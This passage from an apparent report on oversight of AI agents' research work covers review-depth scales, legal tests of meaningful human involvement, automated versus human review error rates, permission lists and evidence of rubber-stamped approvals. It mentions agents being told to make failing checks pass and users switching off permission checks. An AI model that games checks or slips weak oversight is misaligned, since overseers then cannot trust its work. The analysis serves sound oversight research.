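| 4. Explained unaided | Explained the design, the code and the decisions behind them without AI help | Dated notes of the questions and answers, kept by whoever asked | A change to a major training run, or a safety evaluation that decides whether to release a model |

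Each depth includes the ones before it, so someone who explains an experiment fluently but never ran a check on it is at depth 1. The rule is strict because a fluent explanation may come straight from the agent's summary.

At depth 2, the reviewer has to choose the check. If an agent wrote both the code and the tests, passing the tests shows only that the code does what the agent expected. Repeating an experiment helps show whether the result was luck, but a biased comparison will usually give the same biased answer again. A new training method therefore needs depth 3, where somebody asks whether the comparison was fair. A review reaches depth 3 if the reviewer asks a hard question and the work holds up, but a request for a clearer variable name doesn't count.

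*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, helps identify why a review fell short. It distinguishes between whether the right information was available, whether the overseer noticed it, and whether they interpreted it correctly. It also requires the means to stop, override or modify the system's work. Even a careful, competent reviewer cannot question a result properly if they never saw the failed runs.

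A review should go deeper the more damage a fault could do and the harder it would be to notice and undo later. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to software development with agents, uses similar criteria. It lets Claude edit without approval of each change when the specification is tight, little else would break and existing tests cover the code. Research needs extra caution because its failures can go unnoticed. Users usually complain when a product breaks, but a safety evaluation that misses a dangerous behaviour gives a reassuring result.

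Someone other than the agent should set the depth for the whole contribution before the work starts, and raise it if the agent departs from the plan. This need not take much staff time. Suppose agents complete 100 contributions in a month. Sixty need depth 1, at 15 minutes each; 25 need depth 2, at two hours; ten need depth 3, at six hours; and five need depth 4, at 12 hours. The reviews take 185 hours, a little more than one person's working month. Reviewing all 100 at depth 4 would take 1,200 hours, or a month's work for seven or eight people.

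### Legal tests of human involvement

Data protection law distinguishes real human involvement from token involvement, though for decisions about people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee click to confirm each decision. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and it must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the software's output without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

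In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender draws strongly on the score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated people's scores automatically, after which banks decided whether to lend. An AI agent's summary can play the same role in research as the credit score did in lending. If a researcher approves an experiment because the summary reports an improvement, the agent has in effect made the decision by writing the summary.

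Uber deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and said that its employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had failed to show that the employees' part was much more than symbolic. An AI company that reports human involvement should expect to be asked for the same kind of evidence, though probably not by a court.

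Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far profiling produced the decision, and it lets ministers settle particular cases by regulation. The Act makes the test clearer, but it also somewhat relaxes the limits on automated decisions.

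None of these laws covers merging training code, but by their standard the ninety-second approval would very probably count as no human involvement. To consider the relevant data, a reviewer must reach at least depth 1 and have the power to refuse. That minimum is reasonable for a loan, where an official can compare the score with the applicant's file, but too low for a new training method, which nobody can judge by reading alone.

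Copyright depends on who created a work, which is closer to the question of who counts as the producer. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office published *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, on whether people can copyright what they make with AI. It concluded that prompts alone do not make someone the author of the output of today's generally available systems, because the user does not control how the system turns the prompts into a finished work. Revising the prompt many times or merely choosing one output from several does not change this. A person who creatively modifies or arranges the output can copyright that contribution, but not the material the AI generated.

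A company could adopt most of this. Approving an agent's experiment is like choosing an output, and rewriting part of it is like modifying one, which earns credit only for the modified part. But copyright protects expression, not ideas, so a rule based on it would give too little credit for research design. A researcher who tells an agent in one sentence to train both models for the same number of steps may have supplied the most important part of the experiment.

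### Approval, understanding or automated review

People disagree about how much of an agent's work anyone needs to understand. Anthropic's playbook makes a good case for having people direct and approve the work. Before Claude writes any code, a person approves a statement of what is wanted, then a specification, then a plan. Engineers approve plans for routine changes, and a technical lead or architect approves plans for riskier ones. Agents do most of the later review, with human review "reserved for regulated and critical code". Approving a plan is worth more than approving finished code, because a plan is short and changing it only means editing a document. Anthropic also has a later step that compares the finished change with the plan.

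Reviewing the plan would catch many bad ideas early. It would be less likely to catch an agent's mistakes in carrying out a sound plan, or results that the plan did not anticipate, which are common in research. A researcher can approve a plan to compare two models and later not understand why one performed better.

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that oversight requires a minimum level of understanding. They divide it into three abilities: finding faults beneath a plausible surface, rebuilding the reasoning under time pressure, and recognising when work should stop. A reviewer who lacks one cannot make up for it with the others. In software, reviewers need to know the code's assumptions, how it can fail and why its designers made the main trade-offs, but they don't need to remember the syntax. Reviewers have to be tested without AI help, for example by asking them to diagnose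 a planted bug.

Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight fails suddenly. While everything works, the AI fills the gaps in people's understanding, so nobody notices them. When something unusual happens, people have to work out which assumption failed, but can't. This claim is plausible, but Lin and colleagues argue from earlier research and do not measure the point at which oversight fails. Experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, support part of the claim. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at debugging, without being much faster on average. Experienced researchers may lose less, since they already have some understanding to rely on.

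Bodkin and colleagues turn the idea into a requirement for AI research. The people responsible must thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the process, and know the findings and their analysis well. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does beyond what the field understands. The team can share this knowledge, as long as somebody can answer for each important aspect. These limits make depth 4 realistic for large models, where nobody could otherwise reach it.

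Others would let AI do much more of the reviewing. Boris Cherny says Anthropic has already reached step 3 in his "Steps of AI Adoption", where the safeguards are automatic reviews and control over what goes into the agents. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither this step nor the next includes any check of human understanding.

There is some evidence that automated review can outperform human review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes replacing human approval of each action with an automated check, which caught more dangerous commands than manual review in the company's tests. This is not very surprising, because someone who has approved 200 actions in a day is a poor safeguard. But a dangerous command is much easier to recognise than a misleading experiment.

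In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) tested the AI Scientist, a system that chooses ideas, runs experiments, writes papers and reviews them. Its reviewer produces five reviews of each paper and then a final decision. The researchers compared these decisions with those of a major conference, using 2025 papers that the model could not have seen in training. They took the figures for human reviewers from an earlier experiment on how far reviewers agree.

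| Measure | Human reviewers | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (average success rate on accepted and rejected papers) | 66% | 66% |
| Rejected papers that the reviewer would have accepted | 17% | 52% |
| Accepted papers that the reviewer would have rejected | 52% | 17% |

Yamada and colleagues reasonably describe the overall performance as comparable, but people tend to err by rejecting sound work and the automated reviewer by accepting flawed work. Suppose a company used each kind of reviewer on 100 experiments, half of them flawed, and the same rates applied. People would let through eight or nine flawed experiments, and the automated reviewer would let through 26. People would also reject about 26 of the sound ones, which is a lot for a conference but may be acceptable before a major training run. A stricter threshold would probably narrow the gap, and newer models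 may do better. Still, a company that replaces human reviewers because of an accuracy figure should find out which errors will become more common.

Automated review can reasonably replace most human approval of routine code, where a person would have reached depth 0 or 1 anyway. For new training methods and safety evaluations, Bodkin and colleagues have the better argument, that AI review is no substitute for human understanding until someone has shown it is adequate. The reviewing model may share the blind spots of the model that did the work. A company that uses automated review should report it separately from human review depth.

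### When people cannot do the overseeing

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. Such policies can therefore make a faulty system look safe enough to use and shift the blame to the person supervising it. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before relying on either.

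This applies well to a scale of review depths. A company could require depth 3 for every change to training, fill in the records and proceed with methods that none of its reviewers can really judge. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, give a reason to expect this. Developers mostly measure agents by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as separate from the quality of the system, so oversight becomes tiring and the tools for it are poor.

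One reply is that people can oversee AI under the right conditions. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. This suggests that some bad oversight comes from weak incentives, which a company can change. Changing incentives does not help much when a reviewer is already trying hard and the work is beyond them.

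Lin and colleagues have a better reply for that case. They argue that responsibility should follow the ability to verify and intervene, so if the reviewer lacks that ability, the company has to redesign the work, narrow the role or give it to someone who can do it. Bodkin and colleagues would similarly make the organisation bear the consequences of failed understanding, without penalising the individual. Both groups accept much of Green's criticism and reject only the conclusion that requiring human oversight must fail.

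Green's demand for evidence is the part most worth adopting. Before relying on depth 3 for a kind of work, a company could plant faults in old experiments and see how many its reviewers find. If they find only one in ten, requiring depth 3 gives false assurance. The company should then hold the work back or make it easier to examine, and record the depth reviewers actually reached.

### Whether review can change the producer

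Deep review is valuable, but it should not make a work count as partly human. The simplest reason is that the work already exists when the review begins. Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the AI Scientist's papers to a conference workshop, with the organisers' consent, and human reviewers scored one of them above the average acceptance threshold. It would be odd to say that their approval made it a human paper, even if they had spent a month reviewing it.

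Yamada and colleagues had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, checking whether the ideas suited the workshop, the code implemented them correctly and the formatting was right. They changed nothing in the papers. They argue that without this selection the same papers would still have existed in their final form, but among others and at a greater total cost. A useful test of whether a person produced any of the work is whether the same thing would exist if the person had only watched.

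The test works less well for research than for individual papers. If an agent runs 200 experiments and a person picks the one to publish, each experiment would exist without the person, but the published claim depends on the choice. Readers need to know about the other 199, because the best of 200 may look good by chance. Choosing an experiment doesn't make the person its producer, but the record should include who chose it and from how many.

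A laboratory head who had only read the finished draft, even very carefully, would have a weak claim to authorship. An opponent could point out that heads get credit for experiments their students ran. They often deserve it, because they directed the work by choosing the question, obtaining the money and correcting the design, and the student's name still goes on the paper.

Depth 3 is the hardest case, because it covers both questioning and changing. Suppose a reviewer asks whether two models trained for equally long, and the agent finds they didn't and reruns the comparison. Her question improved the experiment and arguably supplied part of its design, but the agent still produced nearly all of it. If she writes a new comparison herself, she has produced that part. At depth 4, a reviewer who rebuilds an experiment from scratch has likewise produced a second experiment of her own, but explaining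 the original does not make it hers.

The argument holds for reviewing alone. It fails only where something recorded as a review included some producing, and that part should be credited. When a person and an agent exchange ideas fifty times in a long session, nobody can cleanly separate reviewing from producing, and "both" is the only honest label.

### Reporting producer and depth separately

A report can avoid most of this dispute by listing the producer and the review depth in separate columns. Suppose the team behind the data-filtering project, which had 40 three-minute approvals, adds a review of the finished work. The reviewer checks whether any test questions come from the new source of training text and finds that some do. The agent removes those questions and repeats the comparison.

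| Part of the project | Producer | Human review depth |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a better filter | Researcher | 1: the reviewer read it |
| Code for the filters | Agent | 0: 40 approvals, with no record of what the colleague opened |
| New data loader | Agent | 2: the reviewer read the code, loaded the same files with the old and new versions and compared the results |
| Final comparison | Agent | 3: the reviewer found test questions in the training data, and the agent repeated the comparison |
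| Written conclusion | Both: the agent drafted it and the researcher rewrote the main claim | 1: the reviewer read it |

If the company needs one depth for the whole project, it should use the lowest depth among the parts that could overturn the result. The loader and the comparison could both overturn it, and the loader only reached depth 2, so the result has depth 2. A fault in the filter code matters less here because the comparison tests the filter's output. Readers can still see from the filter's 0 that nobody has checked why it works, which would matter if another team wanted to reuse it.

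The producer column may soon vary little. In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, a member of the Claude Code team says that asking who made a change is "no longer sufficient", since Claude assists with all of the team's pull requests. If the column recorded only "AI-assisted", every row would be the same, so the company has to choose between "agent", "person" and "both". Once nearly every entry is "agent", the depth column will hold most of the information.

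The same two columns work for a published total. A company might report that agents produced 70% of its research, measured in estimated human hours, and that 30 of those 70 points had depth 0, 25 had depth 1 and 15 had depth 2 or more. Improving the reviews would change the breakdown by depth but not the 70%, so readers could track automation and oversight separately.

### Permission lists

A report on finished work does not show what agents were allowed to do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies keep permission lists, which record what human approval or review, if any, each kind of agent action needs. The paper's examples include modifying production code, starting training runs, deploying models and opening sensitive data. The list gives a default for each action and notes significant exceptions. Companies that use agents already have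 to make these decisions, so writing them down should be fairly easy.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the list may differ from practice, because people may grant exceptions freely or approve things perfunctorily. Adding a minimum review depth to their proposal would help with perfunctory approval:

| Agent action | Default permission | Minimum depth |
|---|---|---|
| Fix formatting in an internal tool | No approval | None |
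| Start a small training run within a fixed budget | No approval | None, but 2 before anyone relies on the result |
| Modify production code | An engineer approves | 1 |
| Open sensitive data | The data's owner approves each request | 1 |
| Start a large training run | A named research lead approves | 3 |
| Change a safety evaluation | A safety researcher outside the project approves | 4 |
| Deploy a model | Senior staff approve | 4 for the safety evidence |

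The company can then compare the list with its review records. Suppose agents asked to start 20 large training runs in a quarter, and a research lead approved them all. The records show depth 3 for 12 of them, depth 1 for five and depth 0 for three. So 100% of the runs were approved, but only 60% had the review that the list requires. Outsiders would learn much more from these two percentages than from the list. Publishing the percentages would also reveal less about the company's security, which is a concern that Chan and colleagues give as a reason for keeping detailed lists confidential.

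Chan and colleagues also suggest recording what kind of human review each sampled piece of AI work had, how much AI helped with the review, and which defects turned up later. With enough cases, a company could see whether deeper review leaves fewer defects. The comparison could mislead, because the riskiest work gets the deepest review and may have more defects for that reason alone. Reviewing a random tenth of routine changes at depth 2 would give a fairer test. If those changes had about as many later defects as the rest, the company could leave routine work at depth 1 and spend the time on its training runs.

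## Using review time and comments as evidence

Most approvals don't record how thorough the review was, so an investigator has to infer it from other evidence, mainly how long the reviewer had the work open and what they wrote about it. This evidence is better for ruling out a careful review than for confirming one. If a reviewer had a 400-line experiment open for only ninety seconds, they can't have checked it properly. But three hours wouldn't show that they had, because they could have left it open without reading it.

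### Waiting time and time on review

Suppose the researcher requests a review of the training-order experiment at 9:00, and the colleague opens the pull request at 16:00 and approves it ninety seconds later. GitHub stores the times of the request and the approval, so a report based on them would show a seven-hour review. If she had asked at 13:00 and he had spent the whole afternoon checking the experiment, the report would show four hours, so the careful review would appear shorter than the ninety-second one.

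Almost all of the seven hours is waiting time, which a company can calculate from timestamps it already has. Measuring time on review, meaning the time a reviewer spent with the work open and in use, needs extra logging. The review tool has to record when someone opens a file, scrolls or types, add up the gaps between these events, and stop counting when a gap is too long, say two minutes. The total will still leave out work done elsewhere, such as reading the code in an editor or repeating an experiment, unless the company logs that too. GitHub's public history doesn't include time on review, so studies of open-source projects mostly rely on waiting times and comments.

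Meta (2022) described measuring both kinds of time for its own code. Its "Time In Review" is how long a change waits for a reviewer to act, totaled over all rounds of review. In early 2021 the median was only a few hours, but the slowest quarter of reviews took as much as a day longer, and engineers with long waits were less satisfied. Meta therefore tried to shorten the waits, including with automatic chat reminders, which cut average Time In Review by 7%.

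Reviewers can respond faster by not reading the change, so Meta also tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change. It expected Eyeball Time to fall if rubber-stamping increased. DX's *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges* reports that the team behind the reminders used the measure in the same way. Tracking both speed and Eyeball Time is a good approach, because a company that rewards speed needs a measure that gets worse when people hurry. But Meta's account gives no figures for Eyeball Time, so outsiders can't tell whether it fell.

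The pressure on Meta's reviewers has since grown much greater. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over one year the number of significant lines in each change that people merged rose by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents. If both figures apply to the same changes, each developer was submitting about three times as much code, and reviewers working the same total hours would have about a third as long for each line. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

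In 2022, Meta wrote that every change must be reviewed "without exception". By May 2026 it was letting some low-risk changes merge with no human review. RADAR, the system that selects them, combines eligibility rules, a model that predicts each change's risk, and an AI reviewer. It had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Engineers reversed these changes a third as often as others, but RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so the lower rate is weak evidence of what human review would have added.

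One purpose of RADAR is to free people to review riskier work more closely. Eyeball Time would be the obvious measure of whether they do, but Adams and colleagues report only the time until a change closes and the "wall time" it spends waiting for and undergoing review. Both could fall sharply without anyone reading more closely.

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that the average change at Google takes about 60 minutes of "active shepherding time" between going out for review and final submission. This figure excludes waiting but includes answering comments and making corrections, which is mostly the author's work, so it isn't evidence that someone read each change for an hour.

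### Review rates and comments in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues had no data on reading time for the 2,135 repositories in their study, so they measured how often people reviewed changes and how much they commented. The repositories belonged to 224 organisations, which merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests per quarter. The study compares the period from October 2025 to June 2026 with the first quarter of 2024, before the coding agents it could detect were in use.

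A pull request counted as reviewed if a person other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks of its creation. The time limit keeps older pull requests from showing a higher review rate just because people had longer to review them. The study excluded reviews from accounts it could identify as bots. It divided the pull requests by whether they carried traces of AI use, though some AI work will have gone undetected.

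| Measure | No AI detected, early 2024 | No AI detected, June 2026 | AI detected, June 2026 | Very high-volume accounts, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests that a person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% | 20% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 0.80 |
| Lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 | 732 |
| Comments per reviewed pull request | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

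(The last two rows follow from the study's monthly totals.)

The review rate for changes without detected AI use stayed near 80%. The rate for AI changes was usually lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. For the very high-volume accounts, the "fleet operators" described earlier, it fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their early 2024 level for changes without detected AI use and to 36% for AI changes.

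Much of the drop in comments per line, which can look like a collapse in attention, comes from the larger size of the changes. A reviewed pull request without detected AI was about 65% longer in June 2026 than in early 2024, and one with AI was more than twice as long. Comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter. Pull requests with and without detected AI received almost the same number of comments, so reviewers commented less per line on AI changes because those changes were longer.

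The better measure depends on what the extra lines were. The study's totals include deleted lines and generated files, many of which nobody needs to read. If these made up most of the growth, the fall of a quarter is closer to the real change in reviewers' effort. If most of the growth was new logic, reviewers were covering much more material with fewer comments, and the steeper fall is the fairer measure. The real change is probably between the two figures.

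The gap in review rates between AI and other changes is also weaker evidence than it looks. It disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of core contributors rather than pull requests, as noted in the discussion of counting units. This is most likely because AI changes are concentrated in busy repositories that review a smaller share of all changes. Suppose a busy repository reviews 60% of its changes and a quieter one reviews 90%, whoever made them. If the busy one has 900 AI changes and 1,000 others, and the quiet one has 100 AI changes and 1,000 others, the combined review rates are 63% for AI changes and 75% for the rest, even though neither repository treats AI changes differently.

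So there is little sign that reviewers in a given project let AI work through more readily. But the combined rate still matters for measuring how much AI work went unreviewed. In June 2026, 29% of merged AI changes had no review from a second person, and reweighting does not change that figure.

Reweighting does not close the gap for the high-volume accounts either, since it raises their June rate only from 20% to about 44%, compared with 78% for everyone else. Among the 332 repositories that were active in all four quarters, the high-volume accounts' rate was typically about 40%, so part of the steep decline came from newer or less active projects. Because these accounts are defined by volume alone, their low rates are better evidence about bulk submission than about AI.

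### Whether reviewers become less careful with experience

A company's review rate may stay the same for years while each review becomes less thorough. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 11,429 reviews, made over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the first and last tenths, comments per review fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79, and the comments got shorter.

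Over the same period, the median time from the opening of a pull request to its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think this was mostly because pull requests waited longer in queues, which fits the shorter comments much better than more careful reading does.

The study also checked whether reviewers had become more lenient in general. In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written changes fell, so the rise in approvals was specific to agents' changes. The study concludes that habit is the most likely explanation, largely because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. This is limited evidence of habit, because if the agents had improved, reviewers would have found less to object to and could have approved more and commented less without being any less careful. The coding agents received updates during 2025, and the study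 did not directly measure the quality of their code.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports a trend that seems more encouraging. In its sample of public projects, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones. The paper describes this as running counter to the habituation result, but both can be true. A project can start requiring review of every change an agent makes while its reviewers spend less effort on each one. Its published review rate would then improve even if total scrutiny did not.

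Some of their other results change direction depending on how they classified the person who started the agent. That person was the only one to review 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of human-written ones had no independent review. Agents' work therefore gets more independent review than people's work if this person counts as an independent reviewer, and less if they count as the author. For classifying research, it makes sense to record this person as a reviewer but not an independent one, because they did not write the code and may examine it very thoroughly, but they asked for it and may be keen to see it merged.

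A missing comment does not prove that nobody read the code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 agent pull requests in popular repositories and found no recorded review for 61% of them, though some of these may have been read carefully. Of those with a recorded review, 59% were reviewed by agents alone, 10% by people alone, and 31% by both. As in Bodkin and colleagues' study, the comparison between agent and human work changes when both come from the same projects. In repositories with both kinds of work, people visibly took part in reviewing 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of human-written ones.

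The content of the comments did differ. In those shared repositories, about 26% of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% of human comments on human work. Someone who gives such an instruction may have found the cause of the failure, or may only have seen that the check failed and asked the agent to make it pass. The remaining comments included "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me") and "thanks". A company that counts comments should therefore count separately those that raise a point about the work.

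Other results are mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that a person had made with AI received no comment or review from anyone else, while agents' solo pull requests almost always received some. The paper suggests that the joint pull requests were often easy tasks, but a familiar human name may well also make other people less inclined to check. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than human ones but drew slightly more comments, with a negligible difference in size. Because these results depend heavily on the sample and the definitions, a company should check its own records before assuming that its reviewers have become more or less careful.

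### How often people approve an agent's requests

People also approve an agent's actions while it is working. By default, Claude Code used to ask before it ran a command or changed a file, and a long session could produce hundreds of requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of them. It attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. In August 2026, Anthropic gave a newer figure of 97%.

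A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. If 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of the commands. A more informative result is that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. A user may have rejected a plan only because they had changed their mind, but the rejections show that people engage with a short plan in a way that they do not with the two-hundredth command.

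The other result comes from an experiment that showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command in place of one harmless request partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with its own automated check. Even so, the result is hard to explain if most testers were reading what they approved.

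Anthropic reported that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic finding that fully automatic approval rises from about 20% of sessions to over 40% as users gain experience. Working without permission requests can be reasonable, particularly if an automated check replaces them.

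Approvals are a bad measure of human involvement in research. Suppose two researchers each ask an agent to run the same experiment overnight. One has turned off permission checks, and the other approves 150 commands before going to bed. Their influence on the experiment is the same, but a company that counted approvals as interventions would record the second run as closely supervised.

### Checking whether anyone had time to read the work

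A company without activity logs can still test whether its reviewers could have read what they approved:

Largest share they could have read = hours available for review × lines read per hour ÷ lines merged

Suppose ten reviewers had a total of 400 hours for review in a month, and the team merged 400,000 lines. If careful reading goes at 500 lines an hour, they could have carefully read at most 200,000 lines, or half. The share would be lower if two people read the same change or if some of the 400 hours went on meetings. The team may have an approval for every change, but it cannot truthfully say that a person carefully read all the code.

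The same calculation works for a single project. At 500 lines an hour, the colleague could have read about 14% of the data-filtering project's 7,000 lines in the two hours he spent approving them. That is consistent with the depth of 0 recorded for the filter code.

The result depends heavily on the reading rate, and the research behind such rates is old. Michael Fagan's 1976 account of code inspections at IBM described teams inspecting code in meetings at roughly 150 lines an hour. The limit of 500 is usually traced to a 2006 study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco, in which reviewers who read faster than about 400 to 500 lines an hour tended to find fewer defects. Jason Cohen, who wrote up the study, had founded the company that sold Cisco its review software. In 2009, Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk found that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective rate, based on data from programmers checking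 their own exercises in a training course.

None of these studies included code written by AI agents or reviewers who had an AI to explain it. They also did not assign people to read at different speeds, so some fast reviewers may have found few defects because the code was easy. A line of one language can also contain much more than a line of another. Trying several rates is therefore better than relying on one. At 200 lines an hour, at most 20% of the 400,000 lines could have been reviewed. At 500 the maximum is 50%, and at 1,000 it is 100%.

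Which lines are counted matters just as much. If 150,000 of the 400,000 lines are in files that a program generated from a template, a reviewer might need to read only the template. At 500 lines an hour, the team could then have read 80% of the remaining 250,000. A company should decide which files to exclude before it does the calculation, since it could otherwise keep removing files until the result looked acceptable.

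A team can fail the check and still work well. *Beyond Code Generation* objects that requiring a person to read every line would limit agents' output to what people can review. That is true, but a company without such a rule should not describe all of the work as human-reviewed. If people had time to read only half, the company should be able to say which half they read and what checked the rest.

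### Cigna's claim denials

In two well-known cases outside software, simple arithmetic suggested that approvals were nominal. The news organisation ProPublica reported on one of them in March 2023, describing how the US health insurer Cigna rejected claims. Cigna's software, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), picked out claims in which the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis, and a company doctor signed the denials. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*, ProPublica reported that PxDx had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and that doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

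At 1.2 seconds per claim, all 300,000 denials would have taken 100 hours. One doctor reportedly denied 60,000 claims in a single month, which would have taken 20 hours at that rate. Spending even two minutes on each would have taken 2,000 hours, far more than anyone can work in a month. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reported that ProPublica and the law firm suing Cigna concluded from the speed that the doctors must have been confirming the software's decisions in bulk. Akin Gump's *Cigna Faces Class Action Lawsuit Regarding Automated Claims Decisions* notes that the plaintiffs cited the 1.2-second figure in their complaint as evidence that Cigna did not give claims the individual assessment California law required.

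A few reviews may have been careful even with an average this short. Reviewers could have spent the same 100 hours giving six minutes each to 1,000 claims and no time to the other 299,000. That would help the patients who had those 1,000 claims, but it would hardly support Cigna's case for the rest. An investigator should therefore ask for the full list of times, or at least the median, before describing a typical review.

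Cigna called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and said that the lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. At the end of March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of one suit go ahead. He dismissed the claims that Cigna had improperly denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite them, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reported. He also found that three of the six plaintiffs could not sue on some counts. Courthouse News reported that, according to Cigna, the software had not evaluated those three people's insurance claims.

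At that stage a judge decides only whether the claims are plausible, so the ruling did not establish that the doctors had failed to review anything. No court seems to have ruled on that question since. The timing was enough to start a lawsuit and allow part of it to proceed, but a court would also want to know what the doctors saw on their screens and what they had checked beforehand.

### The foreclosure affidavits

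After the 2008 financial crisis, US mortgage companies went to court to take back homes in very large numbers. In many states they had to file an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone with personal knowledge of the loan records. In 2010, an employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed around 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, which is roughly one a minute in a working month of about 170 hours. He admitted that he had not personally checked that his sworn statements were true. The press called the practice robo-signing, and other large companies soon turned out to have done the same.

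The legal consequences were much clearer than in Cigna's case. In September 2010, a judge in Maine set aside a decision against a homeowner because it relied on one of these affidavits, found that the affidavit had been submitted in bad faith, and awarded the homeowner legal costs. In February 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers, including GMAC's parent company, agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses. In 2013, a former executive of DocX, a company that prepared mortgage documents, received a five-year prison sentence for a scheme in which staff signed other people's names on more than a million documents.

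The main difference between the cases is the testimony. The GMAC employee spent a minute on each document, so he was very unlikely to have checked the records, but he might have argued that colleagues had checked them and that he was confirming their work. His testimony under oath ruled out that defence. An investigator who finds implausibly fast approvals of AI research should likewise ask the reviewer what they did, and find out whether anyone else did the checking.

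The affidavits were false even though many of the homeowners had fallen behind on their payments. Similarly, an engineer's seal on plans the engineer didn't supervise is misleading even if the bridge is safe.

### When time and comments mislead

Recorded review time is most obviously misleading when the window sits idle. A reviewer might open an experiment, go to lunch and approve it an hour later. A tool that stops counting after two minutes without activity will catch this, but it won't catch someone who scrolls down the page while listening to a meeting. A log of which files the reviewer opened helps a little more. If a reviewer spent 40 minutes on the summary of an experiment comparing two models but never opened the script that compared them, he did not check the comparison.

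People will pad their review time if the company gives them a reason to. If the review tool refuses approvals during the first ten minutes, many ninety-second reviews will turn into ten-minute ones with no extra reading. A cluster of approvals just after the ten-minute mark would suggest this kind of padding. Meta uses Eyeball Time as a check on another target, which is safer than making it a target. Reporting it for teams instead of individuals would also make padding less tempting and reduce the sense that the company is watching everyone's screen.

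AI help can make a review look deeper or shallower than it was. Suppose a chatbot writes three good questions about an experiment, and the reviewer posts them under her own name. The agent that did the work answers them, and she approves the experiment. The record shows twenty minutes of activity and a serious discussion, but two AI systems did nearly all of the thinking. Bodkin and colleagues excluded bot accounts, but their method would count her questions as human comments. But a reviewer who uses an AI to find the five lines that matter and then checks them herself may do better work in ten minutes than she used to do in an hour. The chatbot's session record would show which of these happened.

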